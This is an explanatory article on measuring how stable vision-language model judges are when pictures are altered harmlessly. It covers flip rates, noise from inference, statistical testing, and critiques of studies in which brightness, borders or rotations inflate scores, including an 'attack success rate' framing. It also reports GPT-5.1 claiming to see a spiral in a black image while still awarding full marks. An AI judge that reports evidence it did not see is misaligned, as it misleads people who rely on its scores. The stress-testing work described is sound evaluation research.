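A tester can measure how strong a change has to be before it affects people's judgements, instead of approving pictures individually. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) did this for software that recognises objects in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, with about 2,000 participants. Each participant saw a picture for a fifth of a second and said whether it showed a car. The experiment covered eight changes, including brightness, contrast, blur, artificial frost and JPEG compression.

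The same setting for an image change can affect two pictures very differently, so they measured the change's strength by its visible effect. Their scale starts at 0, for changes that people can't see or that improve the picture, and approaches 1 as the visual information disappears. For each change, they looked for two limits: the point at which people become significantly less accurate, and the point at which people's answers become significantly less consistent with the answers to the original pictures.

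For brightness, the accuracy and consistency limits were both 0.87, so people coped with severe changes. For random colour changes, both were 0.48. Contrast had an accuracy limit of 0.77 but a consistency limit of only 0.28. This can happen if new mistakes and new correct answers roughly cancel out, so accuracy barely changes even though individual answers do.

Hu and colleagues stress that each limit applies only to the task, type of picture and type of change it was derived from. For JPEG compression, the accuracy limit was 0.94 in the first set of pictures and 0.60 in a second set with much lower resolution. Their scale is designed for changes such as noise and blur, and doesn't cover crops or rotations. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to 14 changes and to the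 full range from untouched to unrecognisable pictures. They found a larger gap between neural networks and people than earlier benchmarks had shown.

None of these limits would be safe for a judge that rates pictures out of ten, because people can recognise a car in a photograph that they would call badly overexposed. To find suitable limits, a tester would have to have people rate images by the judge's own criterion and find the strength of change at which their ratings start to move.

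### Should a judge be steadier than people?

Huang and colleagues' formula requires the verdict to stay the same whenever the quality does. Hu and colleagues are more lenient in one respect. Because perfect consistency may not be achievable, they require a system to be as consistent across the whole range of changes that people tolerate as it is under barely visible ones. That range is wide enough to include heavy frost, through which people can still recognise a car. The system has to manage this too, and testing only tiny changes would not show whether it can.

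The correct verdict is less clear when human ratings also change. Suppose people rate the balloon picture 6.2 on average for overall quality and a brighter copy 6.8, and the difference is too large to be chance. This could be a human bias that a good judge should not share. But if overall quality means how good the picture looks to people, the brighter copy is better, and a judge that scores both the same is wrong.

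The answer depends on the criterion. The number of balloons in an image is a fact, so if brightness affects how people count them, they are making an error that the judge should avoid. For attractiveness, if the judge is meant to stand in for human raters, there is no better standard than their average response, so the judge's score should change when theirs does.

Many criteria combine fact and taste. A rating for "editing quality", for example, covers visible mistakes, which are matters of fact, and overall appearance, which is partly a matter of taste. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks focus on the requested edit. To separate bias from a fair penalty for how the altered picture looks, they would need people to rate both versions on the same scale the judge uses.

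Agarwal and colleagues call an image change harmless if people find the caption equally acceptable afterwards, and a check of 480 pairs largely confirmed that their changes were harmless. Even so, they do not claim that a scorer is defective whenever it favours typical-looking pictures. They object to using such a scorer for rankings or training without disclosing the preference.

Individual human ratings also vary around their average, which is different from a shift in the average itself. If both versions of the balloon picture average 6.5, with individual ratings from 5 to 8, the judge has no reason to favour either version. The spread suggests some tolerance for random variation, since a judge whose scores vary by half a point may still be more consistent than a single human rater. A consistent half-point bonus for brighter pictures is more serious, because it remains after averaging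 over thousands of pictures, while random variation mostly cancels out.

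## How is a change of verdict measured?

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge's verdict on the altered picture differs from its verdict on the original. If a tester crops 200 pictures and the judge changes its pass/fail verdict on 24 of them, the flip rate is 12%. The flip rate suits verdicts such as "success" or "A is better", but it is crude for scores because it counts a move from 6 to 7 the same as a move from 2 to 9.

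Testers therefore also measure how far scores move. Let dᵢ be the score of picture i after the change minus its score before. For n pictures, the two usual averages are:

mean absolute change = (|d₁| + |d₂| + … + |dₙ|) / n

mean signed change = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

The table shows how two invented judges score five pictures before and after brightening.

| Picture | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
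| 1 | 6 → 7 (+1) | 6 → 7 (+1) |
| 2 | 5 → 4 (−1) | 5 → 6 (+1) |
| 3 | 8 → 8 (0) | 8 → 8 (0) |
| 4 | 7 → 8 (+1) | 7 → 8 (+1) |
| 5 | 4 → 3 (−1) | 4 → 5 (+1) |
| Flip rate | 80% | 80% |
| Mean absolute change | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean signed change | 0 | +0.8 |

Both judges changed four scores by one point each, so they have the same flip rate and the same mean absolute change. Judge 1 raised two scores and lowered two, so its mean signed change is zero. Judge 2 raised all four, so its mean signed change equals its mean absolute change.

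The absolute change shows how far a single score might move, which matters if a company rejects every picture that scores below 6. The signed change shows whether brightening raises scores on average, which matters more when the scores serve as a training reward.

A signed mean of zero doesn't rule out a consistent bias. A judge might score dark pictures one point higher after brightening and light pictures one point lower. If the collection has equal numbers of each, the mean is zero, and the tester will see the bias only by calculating a separate mean for each group.

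### More variants, more flipped pictures

A tester who crops each picture in eight different ways has eight chances to flip its verdict. *Same Answer, Different Representations* therefore reports two rates: the share of comparisons that flip, and the share of pictures that flip under at least one variant. The any-variant rate rises with the number of variants. If each variant flips a share p of the verdicts independently, k variants flip

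1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

of the pictures. With p = 6%, the any-variant rate is 6% for one variant, 22% for four, 39% for eight and 71% for twenty. The judge is equally stable in all four cases, and the tester has simply tried more variants.

In practice, flips tend to cluster on borderline pictures, so the any-variant rate grows more slowly as variants are added. If the verdict flipped on the same 6% of pictures under every variant, the any-variant rate would stay at 6% however many the tester tried. Real results fall in between. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, 7.9% of comparisons showed a flip, but 37.6% of pictures had at least one.

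The flip rate is the better guide to the effect of a single accidental change, such as a company's software starting to crop pictures slightly differently. The any-variant rate matters more when someone can try many versions of a picture and submit the one that gets the most favorable verdict. Two any-variant rates are comparable only if both tests used the same number of variants.

### Why identical requests get different verdicts

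A judge can also change its verdict when the picture stays the same. VLMs write their output in small pieces of text called tokens, and they calculate a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks one. At temperature 1, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so a judge that assigns 60% to "6" and 40% to "7" will print a 7 in about 40% of runs. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical verdicts, but often they don't.

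Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A company's server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects how the software splits up its sums. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly change the probabilities behind a verdict. A fixed random seed doesn't prevent this, because it makes the random draw repeatable but not the arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

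The differences are tiny, but they can change which score is more probable when "6" and "7" are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation and found it negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Noise therefore mostly affects borderline verdicts, which are also the verdicts that a mild crop is most likely to flip.

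Some software keeps the order of additions fixed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that it slows models down by about 34% on average. Testers who run an open model themselves can accept the slowdown, but those who use a company's service depend on the company to offer this option.

### How large is the noise?

Temperature strongly affects how consistent a judge is across repeated runs. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes 38% to 100% of the variation in repeated essay scores, depending on the judge, to the researchers' choice of temperature.

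The noise that remains at temperature 0 varies a lot between judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) sent the same requests ten times to each of four text judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts in 0.13% of the comparisons between two runs on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 9.7% on another.

Vision judges also vary when they judge the same images again. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026), Claude compared each pair of pictures three times and changed its answer on only 1 to 2% of them. When Huang and colleagues repeated their pairwise comparisons of edited photographs, between 1.0% and 10.5% of the verdicts reversed, depending on the judge. When they had 200 unaltered samples scored again on a scale from 1 to 10, the ratings changed by an average of about 0.2 points for Kimi K2.5 and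 1.4 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Noise raises the mean absolute change even if the perturbation has no effect, because rises and falls both count. An absolute change of 1.4 points after brightening would therefore not be evidence that Gemini is biased. Noise affects the signed change less, since random rises and falls tend to cancel.

Published noise figures aren't always comparable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines the flip rate as the share of runs that disagree with the majority verdict, while Ayyagari uses the share of pairs of runs that disagree with each other. If a judge picks A in eight runs and B in two, Yagubyan's definition gives 20% and Ayyagari's gives 36%, because 8 × 2 = 16 of the 45 possible pairs disagree. The pairwise rate is the right baseline for an invariance test, which also compares one verdict with another.

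An any-variant rate, the share of items whose verdict changes under at least one variant, needs a different baseline. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Ayyagari found that two runs disagreed 4.9% of the time, but 12.5% of items changed verdict at least once in ten runs. A tester who tries eight variants of each picture should therefore compare the result with eight repeats with the unchanged picture, not one.

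### Did the crop matter?

Suppose a tester sends a judge cropped versions of 200 pictures and also resends the 200 originals. The verdict changes for 24 of the cropped pictures (12%) and 18 of the resent originals (9%), a difference of 3 percentage points.

The standard error says how far such an estimate typically lies from the truth by chance. If the two rates are independent, it is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 200) ≈ 0.031,

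or about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the excess runs from about −3 to +9 points. The tester hasn't shown that the crop matters, but hasn't shown that it is harmless either, since an excess of 9 points would also fit the data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 9% and 12%, the tester would need about 1,600 pictures.

The two rates aren't independent, because they come from the same pictures and share the same first run. If the judge's first verdict on a borderline picture happened to be the unusual one, both the crop and the repeat will probably seem to flip it. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no results, accounts for this by using only the pictures on which the two comparisons gave different results.

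In a hypothetical test, 10 pictures flip both after the crop and on the repeat, 14 flip only after the crop, and 8 flip only on the repeat. If the crop made no difference, each of the 22 pictures that flipped only once would be equally likely to fall in either group, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would then occur about 29% of the time. Statisticians call this probability the p-value and usually look for one below 5%.

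If all 18 pictures that flipped on the repeat also flipped after the crop, the split is 6 to 0 and the p-value is 3%. The totals are still 24 and 18, but the conclusion is different, so a tester has to keep the verdicts on each picture, not just the totals.

For scores, Huang and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the rises and falls have similar total ranks. The test looks for a consistent direction, so it can miss changes in a judge whose scores rise and fall equally.

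### More repeats or more pictures?

Repeating each request reduces the noise. In Yagubyan's study of two older text judges, a single score on a 10-point scale had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, so the average of nine scores would have a margin of ±0.4. For pairwise verdicts, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 87% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and ran these tests at temperature 1, so other tests may need fewer repeats.

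Repeats also make a consistent bias easier to see, because they shrink the noise but not the bias.

If the tester only wants the average effect, more pictures usually help more than more repeats, because noise also averages out across pictures. On Ayyagari's leaderboard of ten models, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with itself on about 5% of comparisons, yet the same models made the top three and the top five in all ten runs. But a claim about a single picture requires repeats.

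Variants of one picture can't be counted as separate pictures, because their results may be related. Eight crops of each of 200 photographs produce 1,600 comparisons, but if one photograph is borderline, the verdicts on all eight of its crops may flip together. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), which tests how VLMs weigh text against images, accounts for this with a bootstrap. The bootstrap repeatedly draws pictures at random from the collection, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result each time, keeping all the results for a picture together. The spread of the recalculated results gives the margin of error.

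### Testing many changes at once

Huang and colleagues report score changes for twelve manipulations, five judges and three ratings, which makes 180 comparisons. If none of the manipulations had any effect, a 5% significance threshold would still produce about nine false positives.

They correct for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that a tester calls significant. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and calls the results with the k smallest p-values significant.

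For example, say a tester tries eight image changes and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.03 and 0.04, and four above 0.2. Before correction, four results are below 0.05. The first four Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.006, 0.0125, 0.019 and 0.025, so only the first two results remain significant. Under the stricter Bonferroni correction, every p-value must be below 0.05/8 ≈ 0.006, which leaves only the first.

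Reporting only the strongest setting, as Hwang and colleagues do for brightness, causes the same problem less visibly. Suppose a tester tries 16 brightness factors, brightness has no effect, and the 16 average score changes have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.1 points. The highest of the 16 will still average about +0.18 points. A tester can avoid this by choosing the setting on one half of the pictures and measuring its effect on the other half.

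### When a fifth of the labels change and accuracy doesn't

Some researchers report only how a judge's accuracy changes, which can hide a great deal of instability. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen VLM judges 200 English sentences, each with a phrase that can be an idiom. "Kicked the bucket", for instance, can mean that someone died or that someone's foot hit a bucket. The judges chose between four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal.

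Each judge labelled each sentence without a picture, with a picture of the phrase's meaning in that sentence, and with a picture of its other meaning. Under the guidelines, the label depended on the sentence alone, so no picture could change the correct label. The prompts came in four styles, and in versions with and without an explicit instruction to ignore the picture. The judges produced 52,000 labels, all at the least random setting.

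| | No picture | Matching picture | Misleading picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that differ from the no-picture label, all 13 judges | – | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| The same, for the 7 better judges | – | 15.9% | 14.7% |
| Agreement with the human majority, all 13 judges | 54.4% | 53.7% | 54.7% |

The seven better judges are those that passed, in at least one configuration, a statistical test of whether a model can stand in for a human annotator. Even they changed about 15% of their labels. Across all thirteen judges, a matching picture changed about 20% of labels, while agreement with people fell by less than one percentage point.

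In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how the loss of accuracy relates to the flip rate for image classifiers. A changed answer can go from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. The loss of accuracy is the rate of right-to-wrong changes minus the rate of wrong-to-right changes, while the flip rate is the sum of all three rates. If 8 answers in a hundred go from right to wrong, 7 from wrong to right and 5 from one wrong answer to another, the flip rate is 20% but accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

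When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences went towards the meaning shown in the misleading picture, so the judges weren't simply following the pictures. Omar and colleagues conclude that the presence of a picture matters more than what it shows. However, both pictures illustrated the phrase, so the study doesn't show whether an unrelated picture would have the same effect.

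Omar and colleagues didn't repeat identical requests, so they have no direct measure of noise. They compared labels for the same picture with and without the paragraph that tells the judge to ignore it. Changing only this paragraph changed 11.6% of the labels, or 8.8% for the better judges. These figures already include ordinary noise because the labels came from separate runs, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the higher rates in the table. Some of the effect may still come from wording, because the main comparison added both a picture and the paragraph about it. However, the versions without the paragraph showed the same pattern.

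Adding a picture to a text task is a bigger change than cropping an existing picture, so 15% isn't an estimate of the effect of cropping.

### Coarse scales, ties and the ends of the scale

Suppose brightening raises a judge's internal estimate by 0.1 points for every picture, and the judge rounds to whole numbers. If the estimates are evenly spread, one picture in ten crosses a rounding boundary and gains a full point. The mean signed change is 0.1, which matches the true shift, and the flip rate is 10%. If the same judge gave scores to one decimal place, the mean would still be 0.1, but the flip rate would be 100%. Flip rates from different scales are therefore not comparable.

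A finer scale helps less than its number of levels suggests, because judges favour certain numbers. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three text judges score 15,406 answers in five formats. The scale from 0 to 100 carried only as much information as 7 to 12 equally used levels. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that one judge may use all five values of a 5-point scale while another uses only three. The judge that uses three may look steadier simply because it has fewer scores to move between.

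The tester can calculate a finer score from the judge's token probabilities, if they are available. A judge that assigns 60% to "6" and 40% to "7" has an average score of 6.4, and a shift to 6.45 is visible even though the printed score stays at 6. *Same Answer, Different Representations* tracks the gap between the most probable answer and the runner-up, which can shrink before the answer changes.

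If a judge can declare a tie, the flip rate depends on whether a change from a preference to a tie counts as a flip. Ayyagari counts it as one. If a perturbation changes 4 of 100 pairwise verdicts from A to B and another 12 from A to a tie, the flip rate is 16% when changes to a tie count and 4% when they don't.

Ties can also be common when a tester derives preferences from separate scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared text judges' scores with GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers. On a 5-point scale, one judge scored the preferred answer higher in 16.9% of pairs and at least as high in 85.9%, so 69% of the pairs were ties. If a system keeps the highest-scoring picture and breaks ties at random, its choice can change even when the scores stay the same.

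Near the end of a scale, scores can only move freely in one direction. If brightening would raise a picture's score by one point but half the pictures already have a 10, the mean signed change is only 0.5. This can easily happen with a judge that tends to give high scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores averaged 9.58 out of 10 on one of Ayyagari's benchmarks, while Claude Haiku 4.5's averaged 7.90.

Selecting pictures that scored at the end of the scale can also create an apparent shift where none exists. Suppose each picture in a set receives a 10 in 60% of runs and a 9 in the other 40%. A tester who selects the ones that got a 10 the first time and brightens them will see an average of 9.6, even if brightness has no effect. The 0.4-point drop comes from the selection and would also appear if the tester sent the same pictures again unaltered.

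## What have tests of judges found?

Judges often change their scores when a tester alters a picture in a seemingly harmless way, but the effect varies widely between judges, and some published figures make it look larger than it is. Three studies have measured it. Hwang and colleagues tested judges of generated pictures, Lee and colleagues tested judges of written answers about pictures, and Agarwal and colleagues tested programs that score captions. The most recent judges in these studies include Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, as judges of edited photographs.

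### Higher scores for brighter pictures

Hwang and colleagues built FRAME, a test set of 500 generated pictures, with 100 each of people, animals, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and illustrations. They wanted pictures that matched their prompts to different degrees, so they changed some details of the prompts before sending them to the image generator. For example, a judge might see a request for three flamingos in a meadow next to a picture generated from a request for four flamingos in a rainforest. People rated how well each picture matched the original request on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.57.

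Eight judges scored the pictures from 0 to 5 before and after each change. The table shows how much three of the changes moved the average score. Each range gives the lowest and highest results among the five types of picture.

| Judge | Average score before any change | Brightness | Gamma | Black border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.17 to 2.81 | −0.1% to +6.4% | −0.9% to +7.3% | +1.6% to +11.1% |
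| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.02 to 2.71 | +1.7% to +11.1% | +1.4% to +10.9% | +2.3% to +17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 to 2.37 | −2.2% to +13.7% | +0.1% to +15.4% | −6.1% to +13.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.76 to 3.25 | 0% to +2.7% | −0.5% to +3.5% | −4.1% to +1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.12 to 3.34 | 0% to +4.9% | +0.3% to +4.2% | +0.8% to +5.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.67 to 2.86 | +0.4% to +15.8% | +0.8% to +9.8% | +1.2% to +20.9% |
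| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | 2.72 to 3.84 | +1.8% to +6.6% | 0% to +3.1% | +2.3% to +7.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.17 to 4.51 | +0.1% to +9.7% | −0.3% to +4.5% | −2.1% to +4.1% |

Brightness changes raised the average score in 35 of the 40 combinations of judge and picture type, gamma changes in 34 and black borders in 33. Larger models' scores weren't reliably steadier. GPT-4.1's scores mostly moved less than GPT-4.1-mini's, but GPT-4o's moved more than GPT-4o-mini's, which barely moved under any of the three changes.

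The percentages can mislead because many averages were low to begin with. LLaVA-1.5-13B's average for pictures of people rose by 15.8% after a brightness change, but that was only 0.1 points, from 0.67 to 0.77. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average for illustrations rose by 9.7%, which was 0.36 points. None of the four GPT judges gained more than 0.15 points from a brightness change for any type of picture. Percentages also make judges that give high scores look more robust. Hwang and colleagues call Qwen2.5-VL-32B the most robust judge by average percentage rise, but its scores started 1.4 to 3.2 times as high as GPT-4o's, so the same gain in points is a smaller percentage.

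Hwang and colleagues describe the higher scores as unfairly inflated. They collected human ratings but didn't compare the judges with them, so a higher score could be closer to the human rating or further from it. For animals, the average human rating was 2.52, which corresponds to 1.9 on the judges' scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o gave those pictures 0.67, so a rise brought its score closer to the human average. LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave indoor scenes 4.51, above the equivalent human average of 1.85, so a rise took its score further away. The comparison is rough because people rated only the match, while the judges were also instructed to consider the picture's quality and coherence.

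### A success rate that chance could produce

To summarise how easily each judge can be fooled, Hwang and colleagues calculate an attack success rate, which is the share of combinations of picture type and image change in which the judge's average score rose. There are 34 combinations, because five of the eight changes apply to all five types of picture, two apply to every type except outdoor scenes, and one applies only to pictures of people. The rate was lowest for GPT-4o-mini, at 64.7% (22 of the 34).

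If the changes had no effect and each average were equally likely to rise or fall, we would expect 17. A result of 22 or more would occur about 6% of the time, so even on this simple calculation the evidence against GPT-4o-mini is weak.

The calculation also assumes that the 34 results are independent, which they aren't. For example, all the changes to indoor scenes are compared with the same average for the unaltered pictures. If that average happens to be low, most of the altered versions will appear to have gained.

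A more serious problem is that Hwang and colleagues report only the most effective of several settings, such as the best of 16 for brightness. If a judge's averages vary only by chance, each of the 17 averages (one for the original pictures and 16 for the altered ones) is equally likely to be the highest, so the best altered version would beat the original 16 times out of 17. By the same reasoning, the best of seven border thicknesses would beat the original seven times out of eight, and the best of five positions for added text would do so five times out of six. Over all 34 combinations, about 28 successes would be expected even if none of the changes affected the judge.

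GPT-4o-mini's 22 is well below the baseline of 28. That baseline is only approximate, because a judge with very little noise would often give the same average before and after a change, and such ties don't count as successes. But it shows that a success rate of 65%, or even 80%, is no evidence of bias when testers select the settings in this way.

GPT-4o's average score for indoor scenes rose by 15.4% with the selected gamma factor of 1.03, which moves a pixel value of 64 by about 3. Brightening the same pictures by 60% raised the average by only 13.7%. The unaltered pictures probably received an unusually low average, since six of the seven changes raised it and a nearly invisible change is unlikely to have had the larger effect. Hwang and colleagues report no repeated runs that could settle this.

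### Warning the judge

Another part of the study provides better evidence that some of the rises are real. Hwang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini again with two different prompts. One added a warning to ignore superficial changes that don't affect how well the picture matches the request. The other asked the judge to reason step by step before scoring. Both tests reused the settings that had worked best with the standard prompt, so lucky scores in the new runs couldn't affect which settings were chosen.

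The table shows the results in points, averaged over the four types of picture other than outdoor scenes.

| | Standard prompt | With warning | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for unaltered pictures | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Change after altering brightness | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Change after altering gamma | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Change after adding a black border | +0.14 | +0.13 | +0.13 |

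The rises are almost the same with all three prompts, which would be unlikely if they were noise. GPT-4.1-mini probably did score these altered pictures higher, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. But the settings came from the same 400 pictures, so they might work less well on new ones.

The table also shows that neither prompt helped, although Hwang and colleagues conclude that the prompts have some efficacy. Step-by-step reasoning barely changed the number of points that a black border added. The gain fell from 10.4% to 7.4% because the judge gave higher scores to the unaltered pictures.

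To test whether pairwise judges are vulnerable too, Hwang and colleagues generated a second picture for every prompt. GPT-4.1-mini compared each pair in both orders. For four of the five types of picture, the first set of pictures won no more often than the second. When they added text to the first set, that set won more often for all four types. They didn't test brightness, gamma or borders on their own in pairs, so the result doesn't show whether those changes can reverse a preference.

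### Scoring stability and sensitivity together

Lee and colleagues tested judges of written answers, using both changes that should lower the score and changes that shouldn't. Their benchmark has 1,804 samples, with pictures from 29 existing collections. Each sample normally has a picture, a question about it and another AI model's answer, which the judge scores from 1 to 10.

They applied nine types of change, each to about 200 samples. Five types remove or replace something the judge needs, for example by blacking out the picture or swapping it for an unrelated one. The other four, which should not change the score, are adding a description of the picture to the question, adding an unrelated picture to a text-only question, writing on the picture, and altering its geometry, colours and sharpness.

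Let y be the score before the change, ŷ the score after it and S the highest possible score. Lee and colleagues measure stability with Bias-Conformity (BC), which is the average of

1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, S − y).

The denominator is the most the score could have changed. A score of 8 on a ten-point scale could fall by up to 7 points or rise by up to 2, so if it falls to 7, the result is 1 − 1/7 = 0.857. If the score doesn't change, the result is 1.

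They measure sensitivity with Bias-Deviation (BD), which is the average of

max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), for y > 1.

A fall from 8 to 7 gives 1/7, or about 0.143, a fall from 8 to 1 gives 1, and any rise gives 0. A good judge should have a high BC when the change is harmless and a high BD when the change removes the evidence.

BC values look high even for poor judges. A judge that picked every score at random from 1 to 10 would get about 0.53. The effect of a one-point change also depends on the starting score. A fall from 5 to 4 gives a BC of 0.8, while a fall from 10 to 9 gives 0.889, so a judge that mostly awards very high scores looks steadier than one that uses the middle of the scale.

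Changing the picture's appearance gave an average BC of 0.835, the lowest of the four stability tests. The other three averaged between 0.856 and 0.905. The denominator of BC lies between 5 and 9, so a BC of 0.835 means that scores moved by 0.8 to 1.5 points on average.

Noise could account for much of this. Lee and colleagues ran each judge three times and reported an average variance between runs of 0.8. If that is the variance of the scores for a single sample, two identical requests would typically produce scores about one point apart. Lee and colleagues don't subtract this variation from their results.

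LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained specifically for judging, provides a cleaner test because its variance between runs was 0.0. Its BC was still 0.869, which means its scores moved by 0.7 to 1.2 points on average. Noise can't explain that movement, so the altered pictures must have caused it.

### The steadiest judge barely needs the picture

The table shows how stable judges are when a picture is altered and how sensitive they are to a missing or wrong picture. Higher is better in every column, but a high value in the first column means little unless the others are also high.

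| Judge | Stability when the picture's appearance changes (BC) | Sensitivity to a black picture (BD) | Sensitivity to an unrelated picture (BD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.931 | 0.147 | 0.250 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.889 | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.887 | 0.049 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.867 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.842 | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.739 | 0.141 | 0.277 |
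| Average of all judges | 0.835 | 0.287 | 0.516 |

LLaVA-Critic-72B was the most stable judge in the study, but it hardly lowered its scores when Lee and colleagues blacked out the picture. Its BD of 0.147 means that an answer that had scored 8 would lose only about one point, compared with more than six under Gemini 3 Pro. An invariance test alone would have ranked LLaVA-Critic-72B above Gemini 3 Pro, which was nearly as stable and far better at detecting missing evidence.

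In one example, GPT-5.1 judged an answer about the sum of the numbers along a spiral. It scored the answer 10 out of 10 both when the picture showed the spiral and when the picture was black. Its explanation for the black picture still referred to "the spiral in the image".

A judge that must return a number might have no good way to object to a black picture, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges and let them answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini answered "N/A" for only 9% of the black pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking for 16% and LLaVA-Critic-7B for 5%. When GPT-5 mini gave a score, its BD was 0.123, compared with 0.111 without the option. The missing option was therefore not the main reason for GPT-5 mini's low sensitivity.

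Lee and colleagues also tried prompts that tell the judge to examine the question, the picture and the answer. The most detailed prompt asks the judge to inspect each separately before combining its findings. It raised GPT-5 mini's BD for black pictures from 0.111 to 0.372, but lowered its average BC over the four stability tests from 0.916 to 0.889. For altered pictures alone, BC fell only from 0.872 to 0.864. A judge that relies more on the picture will presumably also react more when the picture changes, so a small loss of stability may be acceptable.

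Built-in reasoning had small and mixed effects. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's BC for altered pictures from 0.747 to 0.785 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.820 to 0.842. The reasoning versions of two Qwen3-VL models were slightly less stable than the ordinary versions.

### Is an upside-down chart still the same chart?

The average of 0.835 may not be a good measure of bias because of how Lee and colleagues changed the pictures. They combined several changes, one of which was always a half turn, a mirror image, a flip or a slight rotation. If their program chose evenly among these four, three quarters of the pictures ended up mirrored or upside down.

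Mirroring an image may be harmless for a photograph of a cat, but over a third of the benchmark's samples are about reading text, charts, tables or screens. Mirroring a table reverses every word and number in it and swaps its left and right columns. Other samples are about geometry, where the answer can depend on position.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the test with such a question. The reader must treat the bottom-left dot of a grid as the origin, find two corners of a shape and calculate the slope of the line between them. The answer under evaluation is −1. Mirroring a line reverses the sign of its slope, so −1 becomes 1. A half turn leaves the slope of each line unchanged, but the corner furthest to the right becomes the one furthest to the left, so the question may now refer to a different line. A judge might therefore be right to change its score.

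In another stability test, which added an unrelated picture to a text-only question, people confirmed that the picture was irrelevant in all 197 samples. Lee and colleagues report no such check for altered pictures, and Huang and colleagues note that the study assumes the combined changes are harmless. The low BC for altered pictures therefore mixes unjustified score changes with noise and with score changes that may have been correct. With only 195 samples and up to ten changes per picture, the published averages aren't enough to separate them.

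### Captions for upside-down photographs

In a July 2026 study, Agarwal and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using simple captions. For example, "There is a dog" is still true if the dog is upside down or elsewhere in the frame.

Only two of the five caption scorers tested are VLM judges. One is a GPT-5 model instructed to score captions from 0 to 10, and the other is FLEUR, which also uses a large model that processes images and text. CLIPScore and PAC-S convert the image and the caption into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are, while UMIC is trained to score captions directly. These three don't write text, so they aren't VLMs in the sense used here.

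Agarwal and colleagues calculated the percentage change in the score for each photograph, then took the median for each of three collections of photographs. The table gives the range of these medians, all of which are increases.

| Scorer | VLM judge? | Vertical flip | Object moved from top left to bottom right | Rotation by 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | No | 6.3–7.2% | 8.3–8.6% | 4.2–5.1% |
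| PAC-S | No | 6.1–7.0% | 8.2–8.8% | 4.4–5.2% |
| UMIC | No | 6.4–7.0% | 8.3–8.8% | 4.1–4.7% |
| FLEUR | Yes | 6.6–7.2% | 8.1–8.9% | 4.5–5.0% |
| GPT-5 judge | Yes | 6.7–7.1% | 8.3–8.9% | 4.4–4.9% |

The typical photograph scored higher upside down than the right way up. Agarwal and colleagues argue that lost detail can't explain the shifts, because blurring the photographs changed the scores much less than moving the object did. Traces of cutting and pasting don't seem to explain them either. The researchers scored pictures for such traces in two ways and removed all those in the top 10% on either score, which made up 15% of the total. The GPT-5 judge's shift after moving the object fell only from 6.6% to 6.3%.

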